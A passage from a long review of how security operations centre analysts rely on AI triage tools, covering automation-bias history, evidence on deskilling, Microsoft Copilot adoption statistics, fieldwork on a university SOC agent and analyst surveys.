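Kahn and colleagues compare the US Army's Patriot missile system with Aegis, the Navy's shipboard equivalent, to show how training and procedures affect reliance on similar machines. Both systems track aircraft and missiles, help identify them, and can fire automatically unless someone intervenes. Both also have modes in which a person must decide whether to fire.

The US Army preferred to operate its Patriot missile system automatically because that was faster, and its 2002 guidance made automatic operation the default. A later review criticised the Army's training for emphasising rote drills over judgement. Crews also had reason to trust Patriot because it had performed well in the 1991 Gulf War. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units misidentified two coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was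 not fully automatic, but requiring human approval did not help because the person confirmed the system's wrong identification before it fired.

The Navy gave people a larger role. Several trained sailors helped identify aircraft, and they could do it manually even when Aegis was operating automatically. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified it as a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a descending military aircraft.

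The Patriot crews accepted wrong information from their system, while the *Vincennes* crew failed to use correct information from theirs. In a SOC, an analyst would make the first mistake by suspending an innocent employee's account on the agent's advice, and the second by suspending it despite the agent's correct finding that the login was harmless. Training that addresses only excessive trust could reduce the first mistake and increase the second.

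Procedures also determine what staff do when the evidence is inconclusive. A 1991 Navy training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty, but it also told crews to assume an aircraft was hostile if time was short and no correct reply arrived. A crew could doubt the equipment, as the manual advised, and still be led to fire on a friendly aircraft. A SOC sets a similar default when it tells analysts whether to escalate or close an unclear alert. That default may affect results more than a general warning about AI errors would.

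This comparison can't show how much training contributed to the difference. The incidents happened 15 years apart, in different wars and conditions, and comparing only disasters leaves out the times crews judged correctly. The comparison is better evidence that trained people can fail in both ways than that either service had the better approach.

Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users, and requalification when the technology requires it. For a SOC, that might mean retesting analysts when a vendor replaces the model behind an agent, because the new model may fail on different cases. The recommendation is sensible, but Kahn and colleagues base it on case studies and do not test whether qualified users make fewer mistakes.

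### The trial that is missing

The experiments cover parts of the question without putting them together.

| Study | What differed between conditions | Tool | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutt and others | Share of real threats during training | Simulated detector | Judging security alerts |
| Bahner and others | Whether trainees saw the tool fail | Decision aid | Managing a simulated process |
| Rosso and colleagues | Detection rules | Rule-based detector | Investigating network attacks |
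| Bono | What analysts saw of the agent's work | AI agent | Sorting reported emails |
| Rajhans | How the tool explained its advice | AI assistant | Judging security alerts |

None of these studies randomly assigns analysts to different training and then tests their judgement of security cases with an AI tool. The trials with Copilot and Dropzone's agent did not vary training either. So there is no direct experimental evidence here on whether training makes analysts better at working with AI. In 2020, Roden and Layman named new training methods for coping with imperfect security tools as a long-term goal.

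Such a trial would have to be fairly large. In Bono's experiment, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the attacks that it had wrongly marked harmless. Suppose a training course reduced that to 30%. If each person saw one such attack, a trial would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, more than twice as many as Bono had. Giving each person several wrong verdicts would reduce the number of people needed, but too many would make the agent look less reliable than it is.

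The trial would also need to report how many correct verdicts analysts overturn, alongside how many errors they correct. Suppose an agent is right in 92% of cases and training raises the share of its errors that analysts correct from 50% to 65%. This adds 1.2 percentage points to overall accuracy (0.08 × 0.15). That gain would disappear if training also made analysts overturn another 1.3% of the agent's correct verdicts.

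The point in a shift at which analysts are tested also matters. Ndichu and colleagues define the decline in decision quality as an analyst's accuracy at the start of a shift minus their accuracy later in it, but the main evidence they cite for it is analysts' own perceptions. A trial of training could measure the decline directly by placing some of the agent's wrong verdicts in the first hour of a shift and others in the last, when analysts are tired and have the most reason to accept them.

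## Whether relying on the tools erodes skill

Analysts who use an AI tool every day may get worse at judging alerts without it, since skills can fade through disuse. Newcomers may never learn to judge alerts, because the tool now closes the routine ones that earlier recruits learned on. Analysts may also put in less effort while the tool is running, even though they could still do the work themselves.

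All of these lead to missed attacks, so a manager can't tell them apart by looking at ordinary results. Testing analysts with the tool switched off would help.

| Cause | What a test without the tool would show |
|---|---|
| Fading skill | Experienced analysts score below their own earlier results, and recover with practice |
| Skill never learned | Newcomers score below earlier recruits who had spent as long in the job |
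| Withheld effort | Analysts score as well as before once they know the tool is off and the result matters |

An analyst who has got used to glancing at alerts may keep doing so out of habit when the tool is off, and the low score would look like lost skill. Timing each decision, and paying for correct answers in some of the tests, would show whether the analyst could do better by trying. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, also distinguish people who have lost competence from skilled people who have not been following events. An analyst who takes over the Lisbon case halfway through may struggle only because they missed the first half.

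### What security staff report

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from SOCs at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. All had used language models. When the researchers showed them five risks of using the models at work, over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview. One analyst with more than ten years' experience compared the models to satellite navigation, asked how many people can still read an ordinary map, and feared that SOCs would raise a generation unable to work without the models. The researchers class this as a prediction rather than something the analyst had seen.

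A few participants admitted that they don't always check what a model tells them. Participants named seven human causes of over-reliance. One was losing the ability to check a model's output after using it constantly, and another was never having had the expertise. The other five, which included fatigue, time pressure and growing trust, could affect an analyst whose skills were intact. The interviews therefore offer more first-hand evidence of people not making the effort to check than of people losing the skill.

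*Security for AI is creating an expertise paradox*, Elektrine's repost of an article by the research group 451 Alliance, describes a 2025 survey. About 72% of respondents said senior professionals benefit most from AI, because they recognise when a model makes things up and can correct its course, while 28% named junior staff. The post gives no sample size. The figures add up to 100%, which suggests that respondents had to choose one group, so juniors could also be gaining a great deal. In Microsoft's 2023 trials, novices improved far more than professionals. Those trials measured scores on set tasks, whereas the survey recorded opinions, and respondents may have been thinking about who can safely use the tool unsupervised.

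The same post argues that AI is taking over the work that used to train future experts. That is plausible, but the 72% figure doesn't test it. The Nation's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* reports a prediction by Gartner, a research and advisory firm, that 75% of SOC teams will see their basic analysis skills erode by 2030. *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028*, by Gartner analysts D'Hoinne and Shoard, describes fewer junior roles and heavier reliance on senior staff. These forecasts don't show that any analyst has become less able.

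An organisation can also lose expertise without anybody's skills fading. *Why This Is the Year Roles Start to Re-Platform* (2026), an opinion piece from the professional certification body ISC2, warns that layoffs of senior staff remove the people who can tell a breach from a misconfiguration. Such layoffs would lower a SOC's average score even if the remaining staff were as skilled as before, so a study of deskilling has to follow individuals.

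In a survey by the security company Rapid7, 41% of respondents worried about over-reliance, although 92% said AI enhances analysts rather than replacing them. Neither worry nor confidence is a good measure of skill, because an analyst who always has an agent running sees only their joint results and rarely finds out what they could do alone. Self-assessment can be badly wrong even on simpler matters, as it was for the novices in Microsoft's trial who overestimated how much time Copilot had saved them. An analyst who can no longer recognise a wrong verdict also won't notice when they miss one.

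### Doctors and pilots working without the aid

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and others (2025), as described by Margondai and colleagues, compared procedures that experienced doctors performed without AI before and after AI assistance became routine at their clinics. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures before the change and 22.4% after it. They had learned the skill long before the AI arrived, so the study doesn't address whether newcomers acquire it.

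Critics raised several objections. The most serious is that patients in the later period differed from those in the earlier one in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. If adenomas were about a fifth less common among the later patients, that could account for the whole fall without any loss of skill among the doctors.

Budzyń and others also did not report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do most of the looking, so we can't tell whether the doctors had become less able or were just hurrying. Only 19 doctors took part, so a few who changed their habits could move the average, however many patients the study included.

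Two related measures, the number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly. Margondai and colleagues consider this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. It does weaken the case for lost skill, but advanced growths are uncommon, so a study can easily miss a change in their detection. Margondai and colleagues also cite an earlier randomised trial in which the same class of AI did not improve detection. That makes dependence on the AI harder to explain, though people can become less attentive when using a tool that isn't helping. The detection rate did fall, but lost skill is only one possible cause.

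Colonoscopy resembles triage in that an expert checks many mostly normal cases for an uncommon finding while software points out suspicious ones. But the doctor still examines every patient when the AI is on, whereas an agent that closes alerts takes those cases away from the analyst. Analysts could therefore lose far more practice than the doctors did.

Airlines have relied on automation for longer. In simulator research by Casner and others (2014), cited by both Margondai and colleagues and Gan and Gan, pilots used to automation had kept most of their ability to handle the aircraft but had lost more of the mental skills, such as knowing where they were, diagnosing a failure and deciding what to do next. Triage consists almost entirely of skills like these. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly chosen airline pilots and found that recent practice was a better predictor of how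 well they flew a manual approach than total flying experience. If analysts are similar, ten years in the job may do little to protect the skills of someone who has hardly judged an alert unaided in the past year.

Some regulators require recent practice for this reason. According to Gan and Gan, a US reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active, and one who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Encouragement without records works less well. The US aviation regulator urged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often, but a government audit in 2016 concluded that the regulator had limited means of finding out how often they did. A SOC with a similar policy would have to log how many alerts each analyst judges without the agent.

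### Experiments on learning with AI

Experiments can test directly whether assistance slows learning. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 American graduates puzzles that involved ordering six objects using five clues. Participants first worked alone for about eight minutes. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a 20-minute session either without AI or with the option of spending points on hints from a simulated AI. Afterwards, everyone worked alone again. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each hint gave the correct position of one object and used up either 0.1 or 0.18 points.

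| Group | Gain from first to last session, in correct objects per minute | Time per puzzle in the last session |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (42 people) | 1.95 | 92 seconds |
| Expensive hints (39 people) | 1.66 | 87 seconds |
| Cheap hints (43 people) | 1.32 | 112 seconds |

Every group improved, so any harm in this experiment was slower learning rather than lost skill. The group with cheap hints improved by about a third less than the group without AI, but the evidence for this difference is weak. Wu and colleagues report a one-sided p-value just under 0.10, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.2. Accuracy in the last session was practically the same in all three groups. People who could buy cheap hints took significantly longer per puzzle than those without AI, but the group with expensive hints was the fastest, so access to AI did not in itself slow people down.

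Using the hints may have a larger effect than these averages show, since 33 of the 82 people who could buy hints never did.

Participants who spent a larger share of their time thinking before asking for help tended to improve more, while the number of hints they bought was not associated with improvement. An extra minute of independent work in the 20-minute session was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers afterwards. These correlations may not be causal, because participants chose how long to think before asking, and more motivated people may both think longer and learn more.

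Wu and colleagues also used people's results in the middle session to predict their results in the last one. The predictions were too high for people who had bought hints and too low for people who had not. A SOC that judges recruits on cases they handled with an agent could make the same mistake.

The puzzles are like triage in that people combine clues under time pressure, but they are much easier to learn from. Each has a single solution, which participants saw as soon as they finished, whereas an analyst who wrongly closes an alert may never find out. The hints were always right, so nobody practised judging bad advice. The session took about an hour.

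Shen and Tamkin's 2026 experiment with programmers is a closer match, because finding a fault in code, like investigating an incident, requires working back from a symptom to its cause. According to Wu and colleagues, the experiment found that AI assistance can weaken people's grasp of concepts and their ability to read code and find faults in it, though some ways of working with the assistant preserved learning. But the programmers were learning an unfamiliar code library, and Gan and Gan treat the result as evidence about how skill forms, not about long-term decline. The result is therefore more relevant to new recruits than to experienced analysts.

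Liu and others (2026) found that AI improved people's immediate results in mathematics and reading comprehension but made them less persistent and worse at working alone afterwards. Poor results on a test with the tool switched off can therefore reflect a habit of giving up sooner rather than a lost ability.

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) say in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* that the early studies of AI use do not establish a persistent decline once people lose the assistance. Older technologies also give some reason to doubt that relying on tools erodes skill. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' skills. But they also cite research linking habitual use of satellite navigation to worse spatial memory, which fits the analyst's remark about maps. The effect may therefore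 depend on what the tool takes over.

They suggest that AI could differ from earlier tools because it takes over reasoning as well as storage and calculation, although they regard this as a hypothesis with limited support. If they are right, an agent that only looks up addresses, like the one in the university SOC, is closer to a calculator. An agent that also gives a verdict and explains it does the part of the work that would teach a newcomer most.

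### Whether harder cases teach more

Companies that sell these tools expect them to build analysts' skills. Andesite (2026), which sells an AI system for SOCs, predicts that analysts will mature faster because AI will teach them good practice while it does the routine work, and that senior staff will have more time for demanding projects. Some of the people Thurner and colleagues interviewed reported similar effects. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees said new staff learned the job much faster with a tool that writes training material and fresh test questions. A security engineer at another firm said senior staff had more time for important work when junior staff put their questions to a model.

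Neither account shows that juniors can work unaided. The training tool's badges, which certify analysts' skills, could measure this if analysts earn them without the AI's help. Juniors who ask a model instead of senior colleagues may also learn less of what those colleagues know about the organisation, which a general-purpose model's training data would not cover.

A better argument for the vendors' view rests on the rarity of attacks. In the large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues mention, where about one alert in 10,000 relates to an attack, an analyst reviewing 12 alerts an hour would see an attack about once every 833 hours. If an agent with AIDA's error rates screened the alerts first, the analyst would see one about every ten hours. In Dutt's training experiment, people who practised on a higher proportion of real threats became better at recognising them.

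But the analyst would never see the three attacks in every 100 that the agent closed, which are the ones a human check is supposed to catch. Someone trained only on what an agent escalates would learn to recognise only the attacks the agent already detects. If each alert also arrived with the agent's verdict, the analyst might do little of the independent thinking that was associated with improvement in the puzzle experiment.

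The argument also depends on how a SOC uses the time the agent saves. It might spend that time on difficult investigations, or it might take on more customers or cut staff. Analysts can't learn the work in the junior roles that Gartner expects to disappear. In aviation, automation freed pilots from much of the routine flying, but Casner and others found that their minds wandered more, and they did not become better at diagnosing failures.

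### When a good tool stops working

Lost skill matters most when the agent is down or faces an attack it can't recognise. In a single simulation by Gan and Gan, an organisation decides how much to spend on keeping its reviewers in practice. As the automated checker improves, extra human skill prevents fewer errors while the checker is working, so the organisation spends less on it.

| Checker | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
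|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation in the model bears the full consequences of its errors and knows that skills fade. Over a long history, the one with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest, but it does very badly at the start of a failure. The percentages depend on invented rates of forgetting and retraining, and the mechanism might not hold if a tool makes expert judgement more valuable instead of replacing it.

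Retraining that starts after the failure begins does not help at first. In one example, a team loses 10% of its skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To have just enough skill in the fourth period, the team must start with 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.37, times the skill it needs.

A SOC also needs skilled people to tell whether its agent is working well. IDC (2026), a market research firm, points out that vendors base their claims of high accuracy for triage agents on tests of their own products with their own data. A team that can no longer judge alerts without the agent has no good way to check those claims on its own cases.

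### A staggered rollout

To find out whether a tool wears skill away, Gan and Gan propose giving it to teams in a random order and regularly testing everyone without it. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge design. A small hypothetical version with four SOC teams could look like this:

| Team | Before the trial | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | Months 19–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No tool | Tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
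| B | No tool | No tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| C | No tool | No tool | No tool | Tool | Tool |
| D | No tool | No tool | No tool | No tool | Tool |

All the teams take an unaided test before the trial and at the end of each period. After 18 months, team A has used the tool the whole time and team D has not used it at all. If every team's score has dropped by the same amount, the cause is probably something they share, such as a harder test. If scores have dropped most in the teams that have had the tool longest, the tool is the more likely cause. The colonoscopy study had no equivalent of team D. A real trial would need many more than four teams, because a team's result could change if one good analyst left.

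The researchers would also record how many alerts each person judges unaided and how much training they get. Testing recruits separately would show whether they learn less in teams that have the tool. Gan and Gan suggest randomly assigning extra training as well, to see whether it makes up for the lost practice.

The tests would use unfamiliar cases with known answers, including planted attacks, and would count false alarms as well as misses. Gan and Gan combine the two in a standard measure of how well someone tells attacks from harmless activity:

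d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Someone who becomes more suspicious and escalates more cases has higher recall, but d′ stays the same unless they also get better at telling the cases apart. With a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 5%, d′ is 1.645. If recall drops to 45% and the false positive rate stays the same, d′ falls by about 0.13.

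A drop that small is hard to detect. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 real errors and 100 clean cases measures one person's d′ with a standard error of about 0.25, twice the drop itself. Even if test noise were the only source of variation, a study would need about 63 analysts, each tested before and after, to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. At 12 alerts an hour, each test would take nearly 17 hours, and the whole study would take about 2,100 hours of analysts' time. Bigger losses over longer periods would take less testing to detect.

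Gan and Gan propose the design but report no results from a SOC. A security team trying it would have to make some analysts wait for the tool, because the comparison ends when the last team gets it. Measuring skills that fade over five years would mean keeping the tool from some teams for five years, and many of the people Thurner and colleagues interviewed already felt strong competitive pressure to adopt these models.

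## What records and fieldwork from working security teams show

Microsoft's customer records allow a rougher version of the staggered rollout that Gan and Gan propose. Some customers adopted Security Copilot and others did not, so the company could compare how their response times changed. But customers chose whether to buy the tool, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

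### Faster closing at 89 organisations

In November 2024, Microsoft staff published results from 95,522 incidents at 89 organisations that had adopted Copilot and 88 that had not. Organisations that buy a new AI tool probably differ from the rest in size, budget and the number of attacks they face. Matching reduces this problem by picking, from the organisations without the tool, those that most resembled the adopters beforehand. A second method, difference-in-differences, then compares how much each group changed:

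effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before)

Suppose the adopters' average time to close an incident fell from 100 minutes to 60, while the non-adopters' fell from 90 to 80. The estimated effect of Copilot is the adopters' 40-minute drop minus the non-adopters' 10-minute drop, a saving of 30 minutes. The subtraction is meant to remove the effect of anything else that shortened the work, such as a quiet season or an update to software that both groups use. The method works only if the adopters' average would also have fallen by 10 minutes without Copilot.

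Microsoft found that Copilot adopters' MTTR fell by 30.13% in the third month, with no significant change in the first two. A delayed benefit is plausible because analysts may need a couple of months to learn a new tool, but the third month's p-value was 0.0487, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If Copilot had no effect and the three months were independent, at least one month would reach that level by luck about 14% of the time (1 − 0.9513³). With a p-value this close to the threshold, the plausible effects also range from almost no change to a cut of half or more.

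Microsoft left out every incident that lasted more than 12 hours. A cutoff can help exclude tickets that analysts left open overnight, but it can also distort the average. If a team has nine one-hour incidents and one 11-hour incident, its MTTR is two hours. If the longest incident took 13 hours instead, the cutoff would exclude it and the MTTR would fall to one hour, although the team had become slower. The cutoff could also hide a benefit if Copilot mainly shortened the longest investigations. The result provides little evidence about serious intrusions that keep a team busy for days.

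Adopters chose to buy Copilot, so the purchase may have coincided with other changes. Difference-in-differences removes lasting differences between the groups, but not the effects of such changes. An organisation with the money for Copilot might also have hired two analysts or replaced its log system in the same quarter, and all of the improvement would be counted as an effect of Copilot.

Nor did Microsoft measure whether analysts closed the incidents correctly. Analysts who accepted whatever Copilot told them would also have closed their cases sooner.

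### The claim about reopened incidents

*Delivering a Unified, AI-First Defense*, a 2025 Microsoft marketing booklet, gives the 30% figure and also claims that teams with Copilot are "getting it right the first time" because the probability of an incident being reopened falls by 68.44%.

Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025), who work for Microsoft, produced that estimate in *Generative AI in Live Operations*, a study of 378 adopters. Their main analysis excluded organisations that reopened more than 80% of their incidents, which is defensible because a team with such a high rate probably reopens tickets routinely. But when they included every organisation, the estimated fall shrank to 18.90% and was not statistically significant (p = 0.137). None of their alternative versions of the analysis gave a significant result even at the looser 10% level.

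If a SOC normally reopens 50 of every 1,000 incidents, the estimated fall of 68.44% would leave about 16, while the estimated fall of 18.90% would leave about 41. Bono and colleagues describe the improvements in all four of their measures as robust, which is hard to reconcile with their own checks on reopened incidents. They acknowledge that unmeasured differences between organisations prevent them from establishing cause, but Microsoft leaves that warning out of the booklet.

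Even a reliable fall in reopenings would be weak evidence of better judgement. Analysts reopen a case when they find evidence that the first verdict was wrong. If an analyst closes the Lisbon login as harmless and nobody ever discovers the intruder, the case stays closed and counts as a success. A team that trusted its tool too much might reopen fewer cases because it had stopped looking for mistakes.

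The booklet's figure of 22.88% fewer alerts per incident, from the same research, is just as hard to interpret. Analysts may have stopped attacks before they set off more alerts, which is Microsoft's interpretation, or adopters may have been adjusting their detection rules.

### What happened to 108 tickets at a university

Company records show when a case closed but not what the analyst thought of the tool's advice. The fieldwork at the university SOC gives much better evidence of what analysts thought, because Banstola and colleagues could compare each of the agent's draft reports with the report the analyst filed.

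The two doctoral researchers spent about 14 months in the SOC and used the agent themselves before opening it to others for the last four months. They analysed 108 tickets dated from 29 April to 31 July 2026. The tickets came from six analysts, three of whom supplied 100 in total. Analysts used the agent voluntarily and chose which tickets to give it.

Analysts hardly used the agent for the first four weeks because it reported the results of its database searches as text, which they did not want to rely on when a model could have made it up. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each page it had looked up. In the last four weeks, analysts ran 48% of the SOC's tickets through the agent.

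Analysts used the draft word for word in 35 tickets, used part of it in 63, and used none of it in ten. Banstola and colleagues therefore report that 91% of the final reports reused the draft. That count is generous because it includes seven drafts that analysts largely rewrote.

Analysts were less willing to accept the agent's judgement than its text. They kept its verdict in 72 tickets (67%) and its recommendation in 74 (69%). The 69% overstates how often they followed its advice, because in 38 of those 74 tickets the agent had called the alert harmless and recommended no action, so analysts had nothing to reject. Excluding those 38 leaves 70 tickets, and analysts struck out the recommendation in 34 of them, or almost half. In two of those 34, somebody had already done what the agent advised.

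The published counts are detailed enough to work out what happened to each kind of verdict.

| Agent's verdict | Analyst filed "harmless" | Analyst filed "uncertain" | Analyst filed "malicious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, and 34 of those changes made the alert look less serious. They never overturned a verdict of "harmless".

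Analysts changed verdicts and caught some mistakes, which Banstola and colleagues think eases the worry that analysts trust AI too much. This is fair for the alerts that the agent marked malicious or uncertain. But the analysts agreed with all 38 of its harmless verdicts, and the most dangerous mistake is to mark an attack harmless. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the attacks that it had marked harmless. The university's agent may have been right in all 38 cases, but if its harmless verdicts were wrong 5% of the time, there would be an 86% chance of at least one missed attack among them.

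Nobody can tell which it was, because the study has no independent ground truth. The researchers did not have other analysts redo the tickets, and the analysts who filed the verdicts had already read the agent's verdicts. The two researchers agreed on 99% of their coding decisions, but those decisions covered what people did with the drafts, not whether the agent or the analyst was right.

In seven tickets, the agent labeled the activity malicious and the analyst labeled it harmless. The researchers judged that the agent was clearly wrong in one and that the other six were ambiguous. Four of the seven concerned traffic that the firewall had already blocked. In such cases, the agent may well have been right that someone was attempting an attack, and the analyst right that no response was needed.

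The clear error also shows a limit of the screenshots. A computer had contacted a harmless website that tells visitors their internet address. Some password-stealing malware contacts such sites too, and the alert included, as background, a link to an example of that malware. The agent looked up the example and reported it as though it were on the computer. A screenshot of that lookup would have been genuine but irrelevant to the case. Screenshots can prove that the agent consulted a source, but an analyst still has to check whether the source is relevant.

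In another ticket, the agent invented a suspicious web address, and the analyst found this out by asking where it came from. Analysts rarely asked such questions, and they sent the agent a follow-up message of any kind in only 17 of the 108 tickets.

The analysts also deleted the agent's expressions of doubt from 26 reports before filing them. Some deletions were probably justified because the analyst knew something that resolved the doubt. But anyone who later reviews the closed tickets or uses them to tune the detection rules will see a firm verdict with no sign of the agent's doubt.

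### The tunnel alerts

Of the 26 alerts that the agent marked as uncertain and analysts closed as harmless, 15 came from the same detection rule. The rule fires when a computer connects to an address that looks like a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a machine on a private network reachable from the internet. An intruder can use a tunnel to keep hidden access to a network, but tunnels also have harmless uses, such as letting a student show a friend a website running on a laptop.

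The rule checks only the name of the connection's destination, which is visible at the start even though the connection is encrypted. Each alert looked odd by itself, and the agent's searches could not establish whether it was a threat. The analysts knew that students run their own devices on this network and that a tunnel there is not unusual.

They supplied a base rate, the share of tunnels on this network that are malicious. At a bank where nobody has any reason to run a tunnel, that share might be high enough to justify investigating every one. On a student network it is presumably tiny, so the right response to an identical log entry would be different.

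This is the study's clearest example of people adding something the tool lacked, but it is weaker than phoning the clerk about the Lisbon login. The call produces new evidence about the case, whereas a base rate only makes it reasonable to close the case without any. How reasonable depends on the share of tunnels that are malicious, which nobody measured. The chance that the analysts wrongly closed at least one of the 15 is about 3% if one tunnel in 500 is malicious, and 26% if one in 50 is.

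A person also doesn't have to supply this knowledge each time. Analysts could rewrite the agent's standing instructions, and about half of the tickets ran under instructions that an analyst had written. Adding a line that students often run tunnels might have settled most of these alerts, though the exception would have to exclude machines like the payroll server, where a tunnel would be alarming. Someone who knows the network would still have to write the exception and update it when the network changes, but the SOC would need that expertise less often.

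Some gaps were harder to fill with a written instruction. In 12 tickets, the agent's searches returned no results, and the analyst manually identified the device, its user or the content of the traffic.

### Who was allowed to use the agent

The researchers gave the tool only to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered experienced, assuming that these analysts would be more likely to notice wrong information in its drafts. The study could not test this assumption because no novices took part.

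The analysts counted as "experienced" had been in the SOC for at least six months, and the student analysts, who made up most of the staff, worked 10 to 20 hours a week. Six months at that pace is 260 to 520 hours, or about seven to 13 weeks of full-time work. The tunnel alerts suggest that people can gain valuable knowledge of a network in that time, but we can't infer from them what ten years of experience would add.

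The records also make the time savings less certain than the analysts' estimates suggest. One of the three main users closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes and estimated that the work took 15 minutes by hand. Another took 9.9 minutes, compared with an estimate of 10 to 20 by hand. The third took 20.6 minutes and may have saved no time, having estimated eight minutes by hand for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. Unlike the estimates, the measured times include interruptions, which makes the agent look slower than it was.

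Near the end of the study, one analyst who had used the agent for a few months at most told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion" (their name for the agent). The comment shows how quickly unaided practice can stop, though it isn't evidence of lost skill.

Hahn and colleagues did similar fieldwork for six months in the SOC of a multinational company, where two doctoral researchers worked with the staff to build language-model tools for tracing the cause of an incident, finding devices and writing searches. They too describe analysts who were sceptical at first but came to use the tools regularly as they improved. In both places the researchers were studying software they had built themselves. Adoption also shows only that people found the software useful, not that they caught more attacks with it.

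### Why local knowledge matters so much

Analysts used this kind of knowledge long before they had language models. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs and surveyed 20 practitioners. One interviewee said that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives and that analysts still had to look at them all.

Interviewees used the term "false positive" for both false alarms and what one of them called "benign triggers", which are alarms about real but harmless activity, like Microsoft's benign true positives. For example, a rule may correctly find an outdated version of Java on a machine that the company has decided not to update. Interviewees attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers.

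The distinction matters for what an AI tool can fix. A better detector can remove false alarms. A benign trigger can look exactly like an attack in the logs, so a better reading of the same logs won't remove it, and somebody or something has to know about the organisation. The interviewees gave several examples:

- A retailer sold a piece of furniture with "drop table" in its name. The same words are a command for deleting part of a database, so every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the website. The SOC couldn't turn the rule off, because a real attack would look much the same.
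- Analysts spent time investigating a large flow of data from a customer to another company, until they found out that the customer had just bought that company.
- A team saw a flood of unusual network traffic and asked the networking staff, who sat next to them and had no idea what it was. Someone had installed a new security tool without telling either group.
- A customer's network went silent on a Friday, and it turned out that Friday was not a working day there.

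An agent with access to a calendar could have dealt with the quiet Friday, and one that searched the news might have found the takeover. The new security tool would have been harder for an agent to discover, because even the people who would normally know about it hadn't been told. An agent that relies on records can learn only what people have written down, whereas an analyst can keep asking colleagues. The advantage of local knowledge therefore depends partly on how badly an organisation documents its changes, and better records would help both analysts and agents.

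Analysts who know the network still face other pressures. Some SOCs protect outside customers for a fee, and interviewees said that analysts there pass on too many alarms because they fear fines or looking incompetent. The university's analysts kept most of the agent's verdicts, but when they changed one, they nearly always made the alert look less serious. The two groups used different tools and saw different alerts, but the contrast suggests that analysts' verdicts also depend on what happens to them if they are wrong, whichever tool they use.

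In the survey, 18 of the 20 practitioners agreed that detecting and first analysing possible attacks requires a human. They were judging the tools of the time, and only two of them used machine learning, so their answer is out of date for current agents. The sample was also small, and the interviewed SOCs were mostly in Britain and in the security industry. The examples are more relevant today than the opinions because a modern agent would face the same situations, such as the one with the furniture shop.

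### What analysts asked GPT-4

A log of analysts' questions records what they did, without relying on what they remember or are willing to say in an interview. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire put to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. Most of the analysts had three to five years' experience.

According to the summary by Ndichu and colleagues, the most common use was getting help with computer commands, at 31% of questions, while another 22% concerned writing and editing text. An analyst might paste in a long, garbled command from the logs and ask what it does. The use of AI for help with commands fits Microsoft's trial with professionals, in which almost all of the improvement in accuracy was in working out what a piece of attack code does.

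Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and kept the important decisions for themselves. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study*, which covers the same research, also describes analysts as preferring evidence and context to ready-made answers. The analysts' questions do show this pattern, but the set-up left them little alternative. The model could not see eSentire's systems or the internet, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential information, so asking it whether an intruder controlled a customer's account would have been pointless. By contrast, the analysts at the university had an agent that could search the logs, and they accepted its verdicts two-thirds of the time.

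Use was also light, averaging about 69 questions per analyst over 42 weeks, or fewer than two a week, and a few enthusiasts asked a large share of them. Such light use is unlikely to change a SOC's results much, for better or worse. Singh and colleagues found that 93% of the questions matched tasks in a US government catalogue of cybersecurity work, which shows that the analysts were using the model for their jobs. But the researchers did not assess whether its answers were correct or whether the analysts noticed when they weren't. CSIRO plans a follow-up with two years of data and the analysts' own accounts, which could at least show how their habits change.

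### Which tasks analysts want to hand over

In *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) report a much larger survey, which asked 720 analysts how they would divide work between people and software at two stages of incident response. The analysts favoured leaving a task entirely to people or automating it completely, and showed little interest in anything in between.

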